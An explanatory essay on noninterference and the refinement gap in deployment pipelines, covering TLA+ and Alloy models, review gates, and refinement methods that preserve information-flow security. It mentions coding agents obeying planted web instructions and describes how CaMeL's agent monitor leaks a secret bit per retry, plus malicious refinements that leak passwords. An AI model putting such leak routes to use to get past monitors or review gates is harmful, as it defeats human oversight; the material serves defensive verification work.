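# The refinement gap between verified pipeline models and deployed infrastructure

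## Deployment pipelines, noninterference and refinement

A deployment pipeline is the chain of steps by which a software change reaches production, the systems that users depend on. A developer or an AI agent commits a change to a repository. Somebody reviews it, a build server turns the source into an artefact such as a container image, tests run against the artefact, and a release step installs it. Many organisations include a review gate in the pipeline, a step where a change needs approval before it may affect production. The gate is meant to catch honest mistakes and to stop harmful changes from a stolen account, a malicious insider, or an agent that has obeyed instructions planted in a web page.

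Teams would like to prove that every path from an unreviewed change to production goes through the gate. These paths can be indirect. An unreviewed change might alter a build script that runs before anyone approves it, fill a cache that a later build reads, or edit the file that determines which version the release step installs. A list of forbidden actions would probably miss some. Noninterference, a computer security definition from 1982, needs no such list because it rules out influence regardless of how it travels.

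### A pipeline with four parts

A pipeline with four parts is enough to show the problem. An agent, which may be a person or a coding agent built on a language model, proposes changes. A reviewer reads the proposals and approves some of them. A release step installs the approved changes, and a production store holds whatever is live. The table gives the policy, which is the same for either kind of agent. It specifies whether the part in each row may directly influence the part in each column.

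| From | To agent | To reviewer | To release step | To production store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | – | allowed (proposals) | **forbidden** | **forbidden** |
| Reviewer | allowed (comments) | – | allowed (approvals) | **forbidden** |
| Release step | allowed (build logs) | allowed (release reports) | – | allowed (installation) |
| Production store | allowed (error reports) | allowed (error reports) | allowed (current version) | – |

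The agent can send information directly only to the reviewer, and the store can receive it directly only from the release step, so every chain of allowed flows from agent to store passes through the reviewer. The policy allows all flows in the other direction because it protects only the integrity of production. A team that keeps customer data in the store would want a second policy for secrecy, which would forbid some of the flows in the bottom row.

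### Noninterference, for secrecy and for integrity

The definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They describe a system as a state machine: users issue commands, each command may change the state, and each user sees some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group sees. The test is deletion. Take any sequence of commands *w*, strike out every command that came from group *G*, and run both sequences from the same initial state. *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if, for every *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

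*output to u after w* = *output to u after w without G's commands*.

Noninterference was first applied to secrecy. If *G* is the set of users with access to secret files and *G′* the set of users without it, the equation means that users in *G′* can learn nothing about what users in *G* do. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete the file do not interfere with user *u*, then *u* always gets the answer "no such file", whatever other users do to it. A system that refused to show *u* the contents would violate noninterference, since the refusal reveals that the file exists. Goguen and Meseguer's framework also covers systems with manual components, which matters for pipelines that require human approval.

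For integrity the roles turn round. The worry is now that something untrustworthy will get in. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, credit the security researcher Biba with first seeing that the two problems are mirror images, and they write both with the same formula. A program *f* takes one tainted and one untainted input, and produces one tainted and one untainted output. It is noninterfering if, for all *a* and *a′*,

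*f(a, b) = (c, d)* implies *f(a′, b) = (c′, d)*.

The noninterference formula requires the untainted output *d* to stay the same when only the tainted input changes. In the pipeline, the tainted input is unreviewed content and the untainted output is what production runs. The formula restricts only where production's content comes from, so a bug that a reviewer approves can go live without violating it. Li and colleagues therefore regard noninterference as a weaker notion of integrity than practice needs.

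In another respect, noninterference is far too strong. Every change is unreviewed when the agent first writes it, so a store free of all influence from unreviewed content could never receive the agent's changes. Researchers who build information-flow control into programming languages deal with this through endorsement, an explicit operation that promotes untrusted data to trusted, usually after a check such as verifying a digital signature. In the pipeline, the review gate serves as endorsement. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (2021) states the resulting rule: endorsement exists to violate noninterference and should be the only way to do so.

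Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) apply the same arrangement to AI agents in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They define a small programming language in which an agent can prompt a model, fork or clear a conversation, and run code that the model has generated. Every value carries a label that records whether it is untrusted or secret. An explicit endorsement construct lowers the untrusted mark, and auditors can find it in the program text. They proved noninterference for every program in the language and checked the proof by machine. The guarantee is probabilistic, because language models' answers vary randomly, and it does not cover what an observer can learn from a program's failure to finish. Endorsing a value's integrity does not weaken the guarantee for its secrecy.

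### Why the gate needs the intransitive version

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, examined a policy with almost exactly the shape of a review gate, in which A may influence B, B may influence C, and A may not influence C directly. He called it an "assured pipeline", a name taken from earlier work. Under the 1982 definition, this policy also forbids A from influencing C through B, because "A does not interfere with C" rules out every influence of A on C. The only reading that satisfies all the clauses splits B into two isolated halves, one that is influenced by A and one that influences C. In a review gate, the reviewer's approvals would then have no connection to the proposals they read.

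Intransitive noninterference repairs this by changing the rule for striking out actions. Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory definition in the 1980s, and Rushby made it precise. Under the new rule, we start with a set of parts containing only the observer and go through the run backwards. If the part that performed an action may directly influence any member of the set, we keep the action and add that part to the set. Otherwise, we strike the action out. The system is secure if the observer sees the same thing after the shortened run as after the full one.

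Take a run of four actions, with the production store as observer:

1. The agent proposes a change.
2. The reviewer approves it.
3. The agent pushes a further edit to the same change.
4. The release step installs the change.

Action 4 stays because the release step may influence the store. Action 3 is removed because the set so far contains only the store and the release step, and the agent may influence neither. Action 2 stays because the reviewer may influence the release step, and action 1 stays because the agent may influence the reviewer. The store must therefore look the same after actions 1, 2, 3 and 4 as after 1, 2 and 4. A release step fails this test if it installs the newest version of a branch when the reviewer saw an older one. The original 1982 rule would have removed every action except 4, so production would have had to look as though nobody had proposed or approved anything.

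If the agent instead pushes its edit just before the approval, while the reviewer still has the old version on the screen, every action survives the backward pass, and the definition places no restriction on what the store may contain. The edit may affect the store because the reviewer acted after it, whether or not the reviewer read it. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem. Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, goes further and argues that the Haigh–Young definition accepts some systems whose flows contradict the intention of such policies. Even one of the stricter definitions that van der Meyden proposes accepts an intermediary that forwards an email attachment without opening it, which is equivalent to a reviewer approving a binary file without looking at it.

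A useful claim about the gate thus combines intransitive noninterference with a rule that the release step installs only the exact content the reviewer approved.

### What TLA+ and Alloy models are

To prove either part, somebody has to write the pipeline down in a form that a tool can analyse. TLA+, created by Leslie Lamport, is a language for this based on ordinary mathematics. A TLA+ specification describes a system above the level of code. As Lamport explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, it consists mainly of a condition on the initial state and a next-state relation that determines which steps may follow. The four-part pipeline can be specified in a few lines.

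```
Init    == proposed = {} /\ approved = {} /\ live = {}
Propose == \E c \in Changes :
             proposed' = proposed \cup {c} /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, live>>
Approve == \E c \in proposed :
             approved' = approved \cup {c} /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, live>>
Release == \E c \in approved :
             live' = {c} /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, approved>>
Next    == Propose \/ Approve \/ Release
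Spec    == Init /\ [][Next]_<<proposed, approved, live>>
```

A prime marks a variable's value after the step, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there is". The content rule, that everything live has approval, becomes `live \subseteq approved`. This is an invariant, a statement that must hold in every reachable state.

TLC, the checker engineers use most with TLA+, starts from the initial state, generates every state that the steps can lead to, and tests the invariant in each. This works only if the set `Changes` is finite and small. The model has 15 reachable states with two possible changes, 54 with three, and 255,879 with ten. If the invariant fails in a state, TLC prints the sequence of steps that led to it. The check finds only things the pipeline does wrong, so a pipeline that never released anything would pass unless the author adds a condition that certain steps must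 eventually happen.

Alloy, from Daniel Jackson's group at MIT, suits questions about structure, such as whether any assignment of permissions lets someone approve their own change. An Alloy model declares sets of objects and relations between them (changes, reviewers, who approved what), together with logical constraints. The user sets a scope, say at most five objects of each kind. The analyser translates the question into a very large formula of true-or-false variables, and a solver searches for a counterexample within that scope. This approach assumes that most design errors show up in small cases. Practical Alloy's *About Alloy* records that changing state and temporal logic became a standard part of the language with version 6. The length of runs is also bounded, and the Alloy documentation gives ten steps as the default. It also describes an unbounded mode, which may take very long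 or run out of memory, and recommends it only for small models in which the bounded search no longer finds anything.

Neither part of the claim about the gate is hard to write down, but they are different kinds of property. The content rule is a trace property, which means that each trace, or possible run of the system, can be checked against it separately. Noninterference compares a run with another run that lacks some of its actions, so no single run can show that it holds. *Hyperproperties*, the paper that introduced the term, defines a hyperproperty as a property of a whole set of runs and uses noninterference as its example. Lamport states that TLA+ and its tools can assert and check only properties of individual runs. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, get around this limit by placing copies of a system side by side in one larger model, so that a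 comparison between runs becomes an ordinary property of the combined run. For the pipeline, one would give two copies the same approvals and releases, let the agent act differently in each after the last approval, and check that the two stores never differ.

### Refinement

The model above is easy to check because it leaves out nearly everything a real release step does, such as fetching an image from a registry, waiting for health checks, retrying, and writing logs. Refinement is supposed to connect the model to the real system. Basin (2021), in *Formal Methods for Security*, treats systems and properties as sets of traces, and a system is correct if its set lies inside the property's set. Refinement is the same inclusion between two systems, so a concrete system refines an abstract one if the abstract system allows every behaviour of the concrete one.

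The two descriptions have different variables, so comparing them requires an abstraction function, which maps states of the real system to states of the model. For the pipeline, this function might compute the sets `proposed`, `approved` and `live` from the review database, the registry and the list of running images. Abadi and Lamport (1988) study such maps in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, where each step of the lower-level description maps to a step of the higher-level one. Wayne describes checking refinement in *Specification Refinement* as a game in which one makes a move in the implementation, then looks for an equivalent move in the abstract specification. If there always is one, the implementation refines the specification.

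Often the equivalent move is to do nothing. *Refinement in State Based Formalisms* (2016) explains why with the example of a clock whose minute display is covered with tape. Suppose the visible part is specified by the rule that the hour changes at every step. When the tape is removed, the clock no longer satisfies the rule, because the hour stays the same while the minutes advance, even though the hour display works as before. TLA+ specifications therefore permit steps that leave their variables unchanged, and the last line of the pipeline model includes this permission. It covers health checks and retries, which don't change the model's variables.

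Engineers rely on refinement because it lets them do the hard proof once, on a small model. If every trace of the model has a trace property, and every trace of the real system corresponds to a trace of the model, the real system has the property too. When the release step changes, engineers only need to show that the new version still refines the model. Goguen and Meseguer proposed this route in 1982: verify the policy for a high-level specification, then verify that a lower-level machine implements the specification correctly, perhaps through several intermediate machines. The argument is sound for the content rule but can fail for noninterference, since a correct refinement of a secure specification may be insecure, a fact known as the refinement paradox.

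### The refinement gap

The refinement gap is any difference between a model and the deployed system that lets a property proved of the model fail in the system. The refinement paradox can cause this gap even when every refinement step is correct. More often, the system does not refine the model, or nobody has shown that it does. As Basin writes, "one verifies properties of models, not the actual systems used", and formal proof cannot establish whether a model matches the world.

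An early example is the model Bell and La Padula developed in the 1970s for military computers. Their interpretation of it for the Multics operating system included operations for changing access rights, and Rushby reports that two of these operations permit insecure flows of information. The model did not treat the table of access rights as an object, so its restrictions did not apply to information that passed through the table. A pipeline model has the same flaw if it omits the settings page where an administrator can switch off mandatory review.

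Garby and colleagues describe a recent refinement gap in CaMeL, a defence that tracks the flow of data through an AI agent's program. CaMeL's monitor runs inside an interpreter, which is wrapped in an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether the monitor blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, which leaks one bit. Proofs of noninterference commonly allow one such bit per run. Because nothing tracks the loop, an attacker can make the program run repeatedly and collect the whole secret one bit at a time.

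## Why refinement can break noninterference

A two-line proof shows that refinement preserves trace properties. Let *M* be the set of traces the model allows, *I* the set the implementation can produce, and *P* the set of all traces that have the property.

1. The model has the property and the implementation refines the model, so *M* ⊆ *P* and *I* ⊆ *M*.
2. A subset of a subset is a subset, so *I* ⊆ *P*.

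The argument does not depend on which property *P* is or which of the model's traces the implementation leaves out. It therefore covers both the content rule and access control, which *Hyperproperties* classes as a trace property.

Noninterference compares runs with one another, so it can't be expressed as a set *P* of runs and substituted into the first line. An implementation that drops a run can break noninterference if the property required that run to exist alongside another that remains.

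### An example with four traces

Suppose that two services, A and B, both have approval and the release step is about to roll them out. Let *u* be one bit of unreviewed content, for instance whether somebody has an unapproved change waiting in the review queue. The agent sets *u* after the last approval, so the intransitive definition strikes that action out just as the 1982 definition would. The author of the model saw no reason to fix the order of the rollouts, which leaves four traces:

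- *u* = 0, A then B
- *u* = 0, B then A
- *u* = 1, A then B
- *u* = 1, B then A

Goguen and Meseguer's equation assumes a deterministic machine, with one output for each sequence of commands. This model leaves the rollout order open, so the equation needs an extension. The obvious extension for this example requires the set of possible rollout orders to be the same for both values of *u*. The model meets this requirement because both orders are possible for either value.

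An engineer writes a release step that starts with A if *u* is 0 and with B if *u* is 1. It produces only the first and last traces on the list. The model allows both, and both deploy only approved artefacts, so the release step is a correct refinement. But whoever controls *u* controls whether A or B is deployed first. If B calls functions that exist only in the new version of A, starting with B causes errors until the new A is deployed. An attacker can cause this with a proposal that nobody reads.

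An implementation has to accept both values of *u*, since it cannot stop people from proposing changes. For each value it may keep "A first", "B first" or both orders, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible refinements.

| Orders kept when *u* = 0 | A first when *u* = 1 | B first when *u* = 1 | Either order when *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | secure | *u* decides the order | B goes first only if *u* = 1 |
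| B first | *u* decides the order | secure | A goes first only if *u* = 1 |
| Either order | B goes first only if *u* = 0 | A goes first only if *u* = 0 | secure (the model itself) |

Three of the nine refinements are secure and six are not. In four of the insecure ones, the influence is partial, because one value of *u* rules out one order while the other value allows both. The proportion that are secure is not a probability, since nobody picks implementations at random, but it falls quickly as the model leaves more choices open. Three services have six possible orders and hence 63 non-empty sets of orders, which makes 3,969 refinements, of which 63 are secure.

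### Properties of sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* explains the failure in general terms. It defines a hyperproperty as the set of all systems that a policy permits, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty if it belongs to that set. Any trace property *P* can also be expressed this way, with the subsets of *P* as the permitted systems. Removing traces from one of these systems always yields another permitted system. Hyperproperties with this feature are called subset-closed, and refinement by removing traces is valid for exactly these.

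Noninterference for systems with free choices is usually not subset-closed. A standard version, generalised noninterference, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. For integrity, "secret" becomes "unreviewed" and "public" becomes "visible in production". The two runs that the engineer's release step kept are *u* = 0 with A first and *u* = 1 with B first. The definition therefore requires a run with *u* = 0 and B first, which the model has but the implementation lacks.

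Refinement can also break properties unrelated to security. For example, a service contract might require the mean response time over all runs to stay below one second. A system with many fast runs and a few slow ones can meet this requirement, but an implementation that keeps only the slow runs refines that system and breaks the contract.

Lamport and Schneider give a test for policies written with all the phrases "for every run" and "there is a run" at the front. If only "for every run" occurs, refinement preserves the policy, because what holds for all runs in a set holds for all runs in any subset. If "there is a run" occurs, their general guarantee covers only implementations with exactly the same behaviours as the model.

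One policy that passes the test is observational determinism, which requires any two runs that look alike to the observer at the start to look alike throughout. Only two of the nine refinements satisfy it, those with a single order that is the same for both values of *u*. The model itself does not. A team that adopts this policy has to settle the rollout order before proving anything, and loses the freedom that made the abstract model convenient, though other refinement methods keep part of that freedom. The 1982 definition avoids the problem in a similar way. A deterministic machine has one run for each sequence of commands, so a refinement that still accepts every command cannot remove any runs.

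### Mantel's counterexample

In the four-trace example, the implementation reads *u* and acts on it. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) uses an ordinary rule about the order of events to show that an implementation can go wrong less visibly.

Mantel uses the perfect security property, a strict form of noninterference with two clauses. First, removing the secret events from any possible run must leave a run that is also possible, so an observer can never conclude that a secret event has happened. Second, wherever a secret event could have occurred, inserting it must not rule out any public events that could have followed without it. This stops the observer from concluding that the event has not happened.

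The abstract system has two public events, *x* and *y*, and one secret event, *h*. Each may occur at most once, in any order, which gives 16 traces including the empty one. The system satisfies both clauses because no event depends on another. A designer then decides that *y* may occur only after *x* or *h*, which removes the five traces that begin with *y* and leaves eleven. One of these is *h* followed by *y*. Deleting *h* from it leaves *y* alone, which is not a trace of the refined system. An observer who sees *y* without *x* therefore knows that *h* has happened.

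In a pipeline, *x* and *y* might be the rollouts of two approved services and *h* a push to an unreviewed branch. Suppose the job that rolls out the second service waits for an event in the repository, and both the first rollout and any push count as events. The second service can then go live before the first only if somebody has pushed, and an outsider with permission to push can make that happen, even though the job never opens the pushed files. A designer could easily write such a trigger to save computing time.

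### What an invariant can establish

The TLA+ model of the pipeline has a free choice of its own. Its `Release` step installs some approved change, `\E c \in approved`, without specifying which. Number the changes in the order in which their authors wrote them, and let an engineer replace the step with this one:

```
Release2 == /\ approved # {}
            /\ live' = IF proposed = approved
                         THEN {Max(approved)}
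                         ELSE {Min(approved)}
            /\ UNCHANGED <<proposed, approved>>
```

Here `#` means "differs from", and `Max` and `Min` pick the highest and lowest number in a set. If no proposal is waiting for review, the step installs the newest approved change. Otherwise it installs the oldest. Every step that `Release2` permits is also a `Release` step, so the refinement is correct, and TLC will confirm that `live \subseteq approved` holds in every reachable state. But anyone who can open a proposal can return production to its oldest approved version, which brings back any security flaws that later changes fixed. The code is deliberately crude, but a release job that falls back to the last known good version whenever a test fails would behave much the same if test failures on unreviewed branches also triggered the fallback.

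"Nothing unreviewed influences production" can mean two things, and proving one does not prove the other. It can mean that every deployed artefact has an approval, which is an invariant and is preserved by refinement. It can also mean that unreviewed content makes no difference to what production does, which no TLA+ invariant or temporal formula over a single copy of the pipeline can express. If a team checks the invariant, proves the refinement and then claims that the second property holds, none of its tools will detect the mistake.

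Refinement still limits the damage, because every run of the implementation is also a run of the model. At the model's level of detail, an attacker can only choose among behaviours the model already allows. The loss is small if the team would accept each of these behaviours at any time and at anyone's request. Rolling back to an old version is useful in an emergency, but it rarely meets that standard.

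### Running two copies side by side

Engineers can check the second reading with ordinary tools by using self-composition, the general name for the side-by-side copies that Lamport and Schneider use in TLA+. In the sequential form, they append a second copy of the program with every variable renamed. They then check that if the public variables of the two copies agree at the start, they also agree at the end, whatever the secret variables held. In the parallel form, both copies run at once.

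Self-composition works because a few runs are enough to demonstrate some violations. Wayne explains that two runs with different values disprove observational determinism, while a single run does not, since all the other runs might have produced the same value. *Hyperproperties* uses the term *k*-safety for policies where at most *k* finite runs are enough to demonstrate a violation. The paper proves that for every such policy one can construct an ordinary safety property that holds of *k* parallel copies of the system exactly when the policy holds of the system. Engineers can then prove that property with an invariant, as they would any other safety property.

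For the pipeline, the invariant is that the two `live` sets are equal. With `Release2`, a short run violates it:

1. In both copies, the agent proposes changes 1 and 2.
2. In both copies, the reviewer approves them.
3. In the second copy only, the agent proposes change 3.
4. Both copies release. The first installs change 2 and the second installs change 1.

If the release step always installs `Max(approved)`, the invariant holds.

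The original `Release` step fails the same check. If changes 1 and 2 are approved and no other proposals exist, one copy may install the first and the other the second. This is a false alarm because no unreviewed content is involved. Requiring the two copies to be equal amounts to requiring observational determinism, which forbids free choices that production can observe. Proving noninterference while keeping the choice requires showing that, for every run of the first copy and every variation in the unreviewed content, some run of the second copy matches. Lamport and Schneider express this in TLA, the logic behind TLA+, by letting a copy of the system appear in the conclusion to be proved as well as in the assumptions. The person doing the proof specifies how to construct the matching run. For the original `Release` step, the second copy installs whichever change the first one installed,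 which is always permitted because both have the same approvals.

Lamport and Schneider write that such recipes can be found for the cases that seem to arise in industry. They demonstrate the method on two very small systems and outline how it would simplify an existing TLA+ proof of observational determinism for PharOS, a commercial real-time operating system. When they wrote in 2021, the fully automatic checkers were not practical for policies that require a matching run to exist, although a newer tool had automated part of the search for recipes by treating it as a game.

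The number of states is a further limit. With ten possible changes, two copies of the pipeline model have up to 65 billion pairs of states. Giving both copies the same approvals reduces that number, but the work of checking still grows much faster than for an invariant of one copy. The check also has to match up the right states of the two copies. In the run above, the second copy performs an action that the first does not, so comparing their third states would be meaningless. In TLA, the first copy can take a step in which nothing changes while the second performs the extra action.

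The method does not work for some policies. *Hyperproperties* gives the example of a system that can split a secret into any number of shares and must never output a complete set, even across all its runs combined. Finitely many runs are always enough to show a violation, but no fixed number of copies is enough for every case.

### No formula in the mu-calculus

Model checkers, the tools that test a finite model against a formula, typically accept temporal logics. The mu-calculus is one of the most expressive of these, but using it does not remove the general need for copies and recipes. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic proved in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* that secrecy in general is not definable in the mu-calculus. The result also covers the common logics LTL and CTL, since both can be translated into it.

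They call a property secret if, for every run of interest, some other run looks the same to the observer but differs in whether the property holds, so the observer never knows whether it does. To prove the theorem, they consider a system that is a finite tree, where each path from the root is a run. All steps carry the same label, so the observer learns only how many steps have passed. If the property depends on the last state and has to be secret everywhere below the root, then every level below the root must contain at least one node where the property holds and at least one where it fails.

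No finite automaton that reads trees can check this condition. Such an automaton has a fixed amount of memory and processes separate branches independently, while the condition requires matching nodes at the same depth on distant branches, for trees of any depth. Every set of trees defined by a mu-calculus formula can be recognised by a finite automaton, so no such formula defines secrecy.

Earlier work proposed checking noninterference by applying a CTL formula to a program composed with itself (its self-composition). Alur and colleagues found that this works for a definition that compares only initial and final states. They state that a similar proof shows no mu-calculus formula over the self-composition works when the observer watches the whole run.

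The theorem is about a single formula that would be correct for every system. It leaves open whether an algorithm can check a particular finite pipeline, and Alur and colleagues point out that standard model checking can handle special cases. Lamport and Schneider's approach is also compatible with the theorem, because their formula includes a description of the system under test and so differs for each system. A pipeline team therefore has no ready-made noninterference formula to add to its list of properties alongside the invariants.

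### Whether "paradox" is the right word

The problem dates from the first attempts to derive secure systems by stepwise refinement. Mantel names a 1989 paper by Jacob as the common reference for it and credits Jacob with identifying two difficulties. First, making a system more definite may make it more secure, less secure or neither. Second, the requirements of two observers can conflict, so that a repair made for one undoes what the designers had already established for the other. Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991) opened *On the refinement of non-interference* by saying that the failure "is known", then proposed a method for preventing it.

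Later authors reduced the example to a line or two. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) gives the example of refining the specification "choose *v* from *T*" to "set *v* to *h*", where *v* is visible and *h* is hidden. The classical rules allow this refinement, even though the specification reveals nothing about *h* and the refined program reveals its value.

Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, showed how a malicious developer could exploit this. Some of their examples use B, a method in which engineers refine abstract machines step by step into programs and a tool generates the facts to be proved at each step. One specifies a login manager with an operation that returns a list of all accounts, each appearing once, in any order. The malicious version sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password is below a guess, and in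 descending order otherwise. By changing the guess between calls, the developer can find the password by binary search, which takes about 40 calls for a trillion possible passwords. A shorter example specifies an operation that returns true or false. Its refinement loads a private key and returns one bit of it at each call.

The weakness does not depend on B's explicit notion of refinement. Jaeger and Hardin built a similar example in Coq, a proof assistant with no built-in notion of refinement. They specified an abstract type with two distinct values, true and false, and an unspecified function from the type to itself. The implementation represents false by even numbers and true by odd ones, so each abstract value has many representations. Depending on the surplus digits, the function returns false, true, its input or the negation of its input. Two inputs that count as equal in the specification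 can therefore give different results.

Jaeger and Hardin remark that "paradox" may be too strong a word for these cases. Refinement compares systems as black boxes, by their inputs and outputs, whereas confidentiality restricts how a system arrives at an output. Refinement is also meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself, such as its leaving no choice open. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, agree that it is "of course not a paradox", and observe that traditional refinement does not preserve speed either. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, explains that designers first decide which kinds of property a refinement relation should preserve, and that the classical relation preserves the kinds its designers chose.

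A harsher view is that the specification is at fault. McIver and Morgan quote the computer scientist Roscoe, who thought it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. Cock (2012), in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, reaches a similar result by calculation. In Cock's example, a program stores a secret bit and then sets a public bit to 0 or 1 by free choice. Suppose we require a security property that survives refinement, in this case that the public bit never equals the secret one. No initial state guarantees this, because the free choice might always equal the secret bit. On this view, the four-trace model was never secure, and the engineer's release step only exposed the defect.

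The two views can be reconciled by asking what "either order" means. Morgan notes that a free choice in a specification can mean that the implementer may decide, or that it is unknown which circumstances will decide at run time. The proof that the four-trace model is noninterfering assumes that the choice is independent of *u*, but the refinement rule lets the implementer make it on any basis. If the author had meant a coin toss, a probabilistic model could have recorded that, and McIver and Morgan point out that a fair coin toss can be refined only by itself. So the objection to the word is sound, but it doesn't help engineers much, because they want to prove a property once and rely on it after refinement.

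### Open choices in a pipeline model

A team that wants the stronger claim has to find every choice that its model leaves open. The `\E` in `Release` is one. The `\/` between the actions in `Next` is another, and is easier to miss because it leaves open when a release happens. If any push can start the release job, unreviewed content determines when production changes, even if it doesn't affect what gets installed.

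Other choices appear only when engineers select data structures. The model's `approved` is an unordered set, but a review database returns a list. If the database sorts the list by latest activity and the release step works from the top, anyone who can comment on an approved change can move it to the front. Every step refines the model, and nobody involved is malicious. Jaeger and Hardin warn about this replacement of a set by an ordered structure. They note that a specification that fully determines every result can stop doing so when the representation of the data changes.

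For each open choice, the team should then write down which inputs the implementation may use to make it. The rollout order can come from a reviewed file, and the version to install can be the latest approved one. Jaeger and Hardin try the equivalent in their login example, requiring the returned list to be a fixed function of the set of accounts, so that its order carries no information. A malicious refinement can still vary its delay depending on the password, because the rule covers results but not timing.

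Once the choices are settled, the two-copy check becomes informative, because any difference between the copies then indicates a leak. The check has to run on the detailed model, and again whenever someone changes the release step. Mantel considered this need to recheck the main difficulty. Without a form of refinement that preserves information flow, designers must investigate noninterference from scratch at every step or leave it to the end, when removing the behaviour that violates it may make the system useless.

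Even a policy that passes the "for every run" test needs care when the implementation has variables that the model lacks. Lamport and Schneider show that such a policy can be carried over to the implementation through the abstraction function, but that the result may no longer be useful, because secret and public data that covered all the model's variables might not cover all the implementation's. For example, if engineers add a cache to the release step, the model has no counterpart for it. A comparison of only the model's variables will then pass regardless of what unreviewed content does to the cache.

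## Refinement methods that preserve noninterference

The refinement paradox has two kinds of remedy. One restricts the model so that an observer cannot see the result of any choice it leaves open. The other allows such choices in the model but restricts refinement, so that engineers can settle them only in ways that create no forbidden information flow. Both need a record of what each part of the system can observe, which ordinary pipeline models lack.

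### Unwinding conditions

Comparing whole runs is awkward because runs can be arbitrarily long. Unwinding conditions are conditions on single steps that together imply noninterference for whole runs. They start from a relation for each part *d* of the system, which says which pairs of states look the same to *d*. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, use two conditions, which allow an action to have several outcomes:

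1. If the part that performs an action may not directly influence *d*, every outcome looks the same to *d* as the state before the action. This is the integrity condition.
2. Take two states that look the same to *d*. If the part that performs the action may influence *d*, the states must look the same to that part as well. Then every outcome from one state looks the same to *d* as every outcome from the other. This is the confidentiality condition.

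In the four-part pipeline, a push violates the integrity condition if it changes anything the release step can read, such as a list of open branches. An installation violates the confidentiality condition if its result depends on data that neither the release step nor the store was supposed to have access to. Although neither condition is stated in terms of chains of influence, together they allow the intended ones. The agent's proposal may change what the reviewer sees, the reviewer's approval may then change what the release step reads, and the installation may change the store.

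Murray and colleagues proved that their two conditions hold exactly when the system has a form of intransitive noninterference. Van der Meyden adds that Rushby's original conditions correspond to one of the definitions stricter than Haigh and Young's, so an unwinding proof establishes somewhat more than the backward pass over a run does.

### Forbidding visible choices

Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf proposed a determinism condition in 1994. A system meets it if the behaviour the observer sees is deterministic no matter how the parties that must not influence the observer act. Refinement removes choices, and such a system has no choices left that the observer could see, so no engineer can make such a choice depend on unreviewed content.

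The conditions of Murray and colleagues have the same effect because both apply to *every* outcome. Their proof that refinement preserves these conditions relies on the implementation reaching only states the model can reach and taking only steps the model can take. A statement about all the model's steps therefore also holds for the implementation's. The proof assumes that every action is possible in every state, so an implementation cannot drop runs by refusing an action.

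When the two states in the confidentiality condition are the same state, the condition requires any two outcomes of one action to look the same to every part of the system. As with observational determinism, the four-trace model fails and only its two refinements with a single fixed order pass. For the same reason, when Murray and colleagues applied the method to the operating-system kernel seL4, they had to make the most abstract parts of its specification more concrete.

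Murray and colleagues' treatment of scheduling carries over well to pipelines. Older formulations assign each action a fixed performer, but a kernel has to look up which thread is running, and that lookup can leak information if the scheduler's decisions depend on other threads. Murray and colleagues therefore model the scheduler as a component that may influence all others but that no other may influence. In a pipeline, the equivalent component is the service that decides which job runs next. If it starts a release whenever somebody pushes to a branch, it breaks this rule, even when the release installs the right content.

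### Disabling events in matching states

Mantel wanted to keep visible choices in the model. His unwinding conditions for the perfect security property are weaker than those above:

- A secret event leads to a state equivalent to the one before it.
- If a visible event can happen in one of two equivalent states, it can also happen in the other, and the resulting states are again equivalent.

The four-trace model satisfies both, since either service can go first whether or not an unreviewed change is waiting. But the second condition requires a matching event to exist, and ordinary refinement may remove it. With Mantel's refinement operators, the engineer lists which events to disable in which states, and the operator adjusts the list to preserve the condition. Secret events need no adjustment. If the list disables a visible event in one state, one operator also disables it in every equivalent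 state. A more conservative operator disables the event only if the list covers all the equivalent states.

In Mantel's counterexample, a system has visible events *x* and *y* and a secret event *h*. The designer wants *y* to wait for *x* or *h*, which means disabling *y* in the initial state. Both refinement operators produce a secure system, but they handle this request differently. The stronger operator also disables *y* in the state where only *h* has happened, because that state is equivalent to the initial one. As a result, *y* has to wait for *x*, and nine of the original 16 traces remain. The cautious operator leaves *y* enabled in both states. It makes only one minor change the designer requested, disabling *h* once *y* alone has happened, which leaves 14 traces.

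If *y* is the rollout of a second service and *h* a push to an unreviewed branch, the stronger operator produces a sensible job that waits for the first rollout and ignores pushes. The cautious operator produces a pipeline that must sometimes stop people from pushing, which is hardly possible. For systems that must accept every input, Mantel gives a variant that ignores requests to disable inputs.

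The stronger operator can also disable every release, as the four-trace example shows. The engineer wants to disable "B first" when *u* is 0 and "A first" when *u* is 1. Because the two states are equivalent, the stronger operator disables both rollouts in both states, and the release step never releases anything. The result is secure and satisfies every safety property the model had. Mantel's framework covers only finite traces, so it cannot require that a release eventually happens. The cautious operator returns the model unchanged. An engineer who asks only to disable "B first" when *u* is 0 gets a better result from the stronger operator, which leaves "A first" for both values.

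Mantel proved that the operators are optimal for a single step if the engineer starts from the smallest equivalence relation that satisfies the conditions. The stronger operator then disables only what it must, and the cautious one disables as much of the list as it safely can. Mantel does not say how to find that relation in practice, and after one refinement the relation is often no longer the smallest.

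Repairs for different observers can also undo each other, as Jacob had pointed out. Mantel solves this by merging the relations of all observers who can see the event and adjusting for all of them at once. The paper considers only transitive policies, which is a more serious limit for pipelines. The operators can protect a release from content that arrives after the last approval, as in the four-trace example, but they do not handle the review gate itself.

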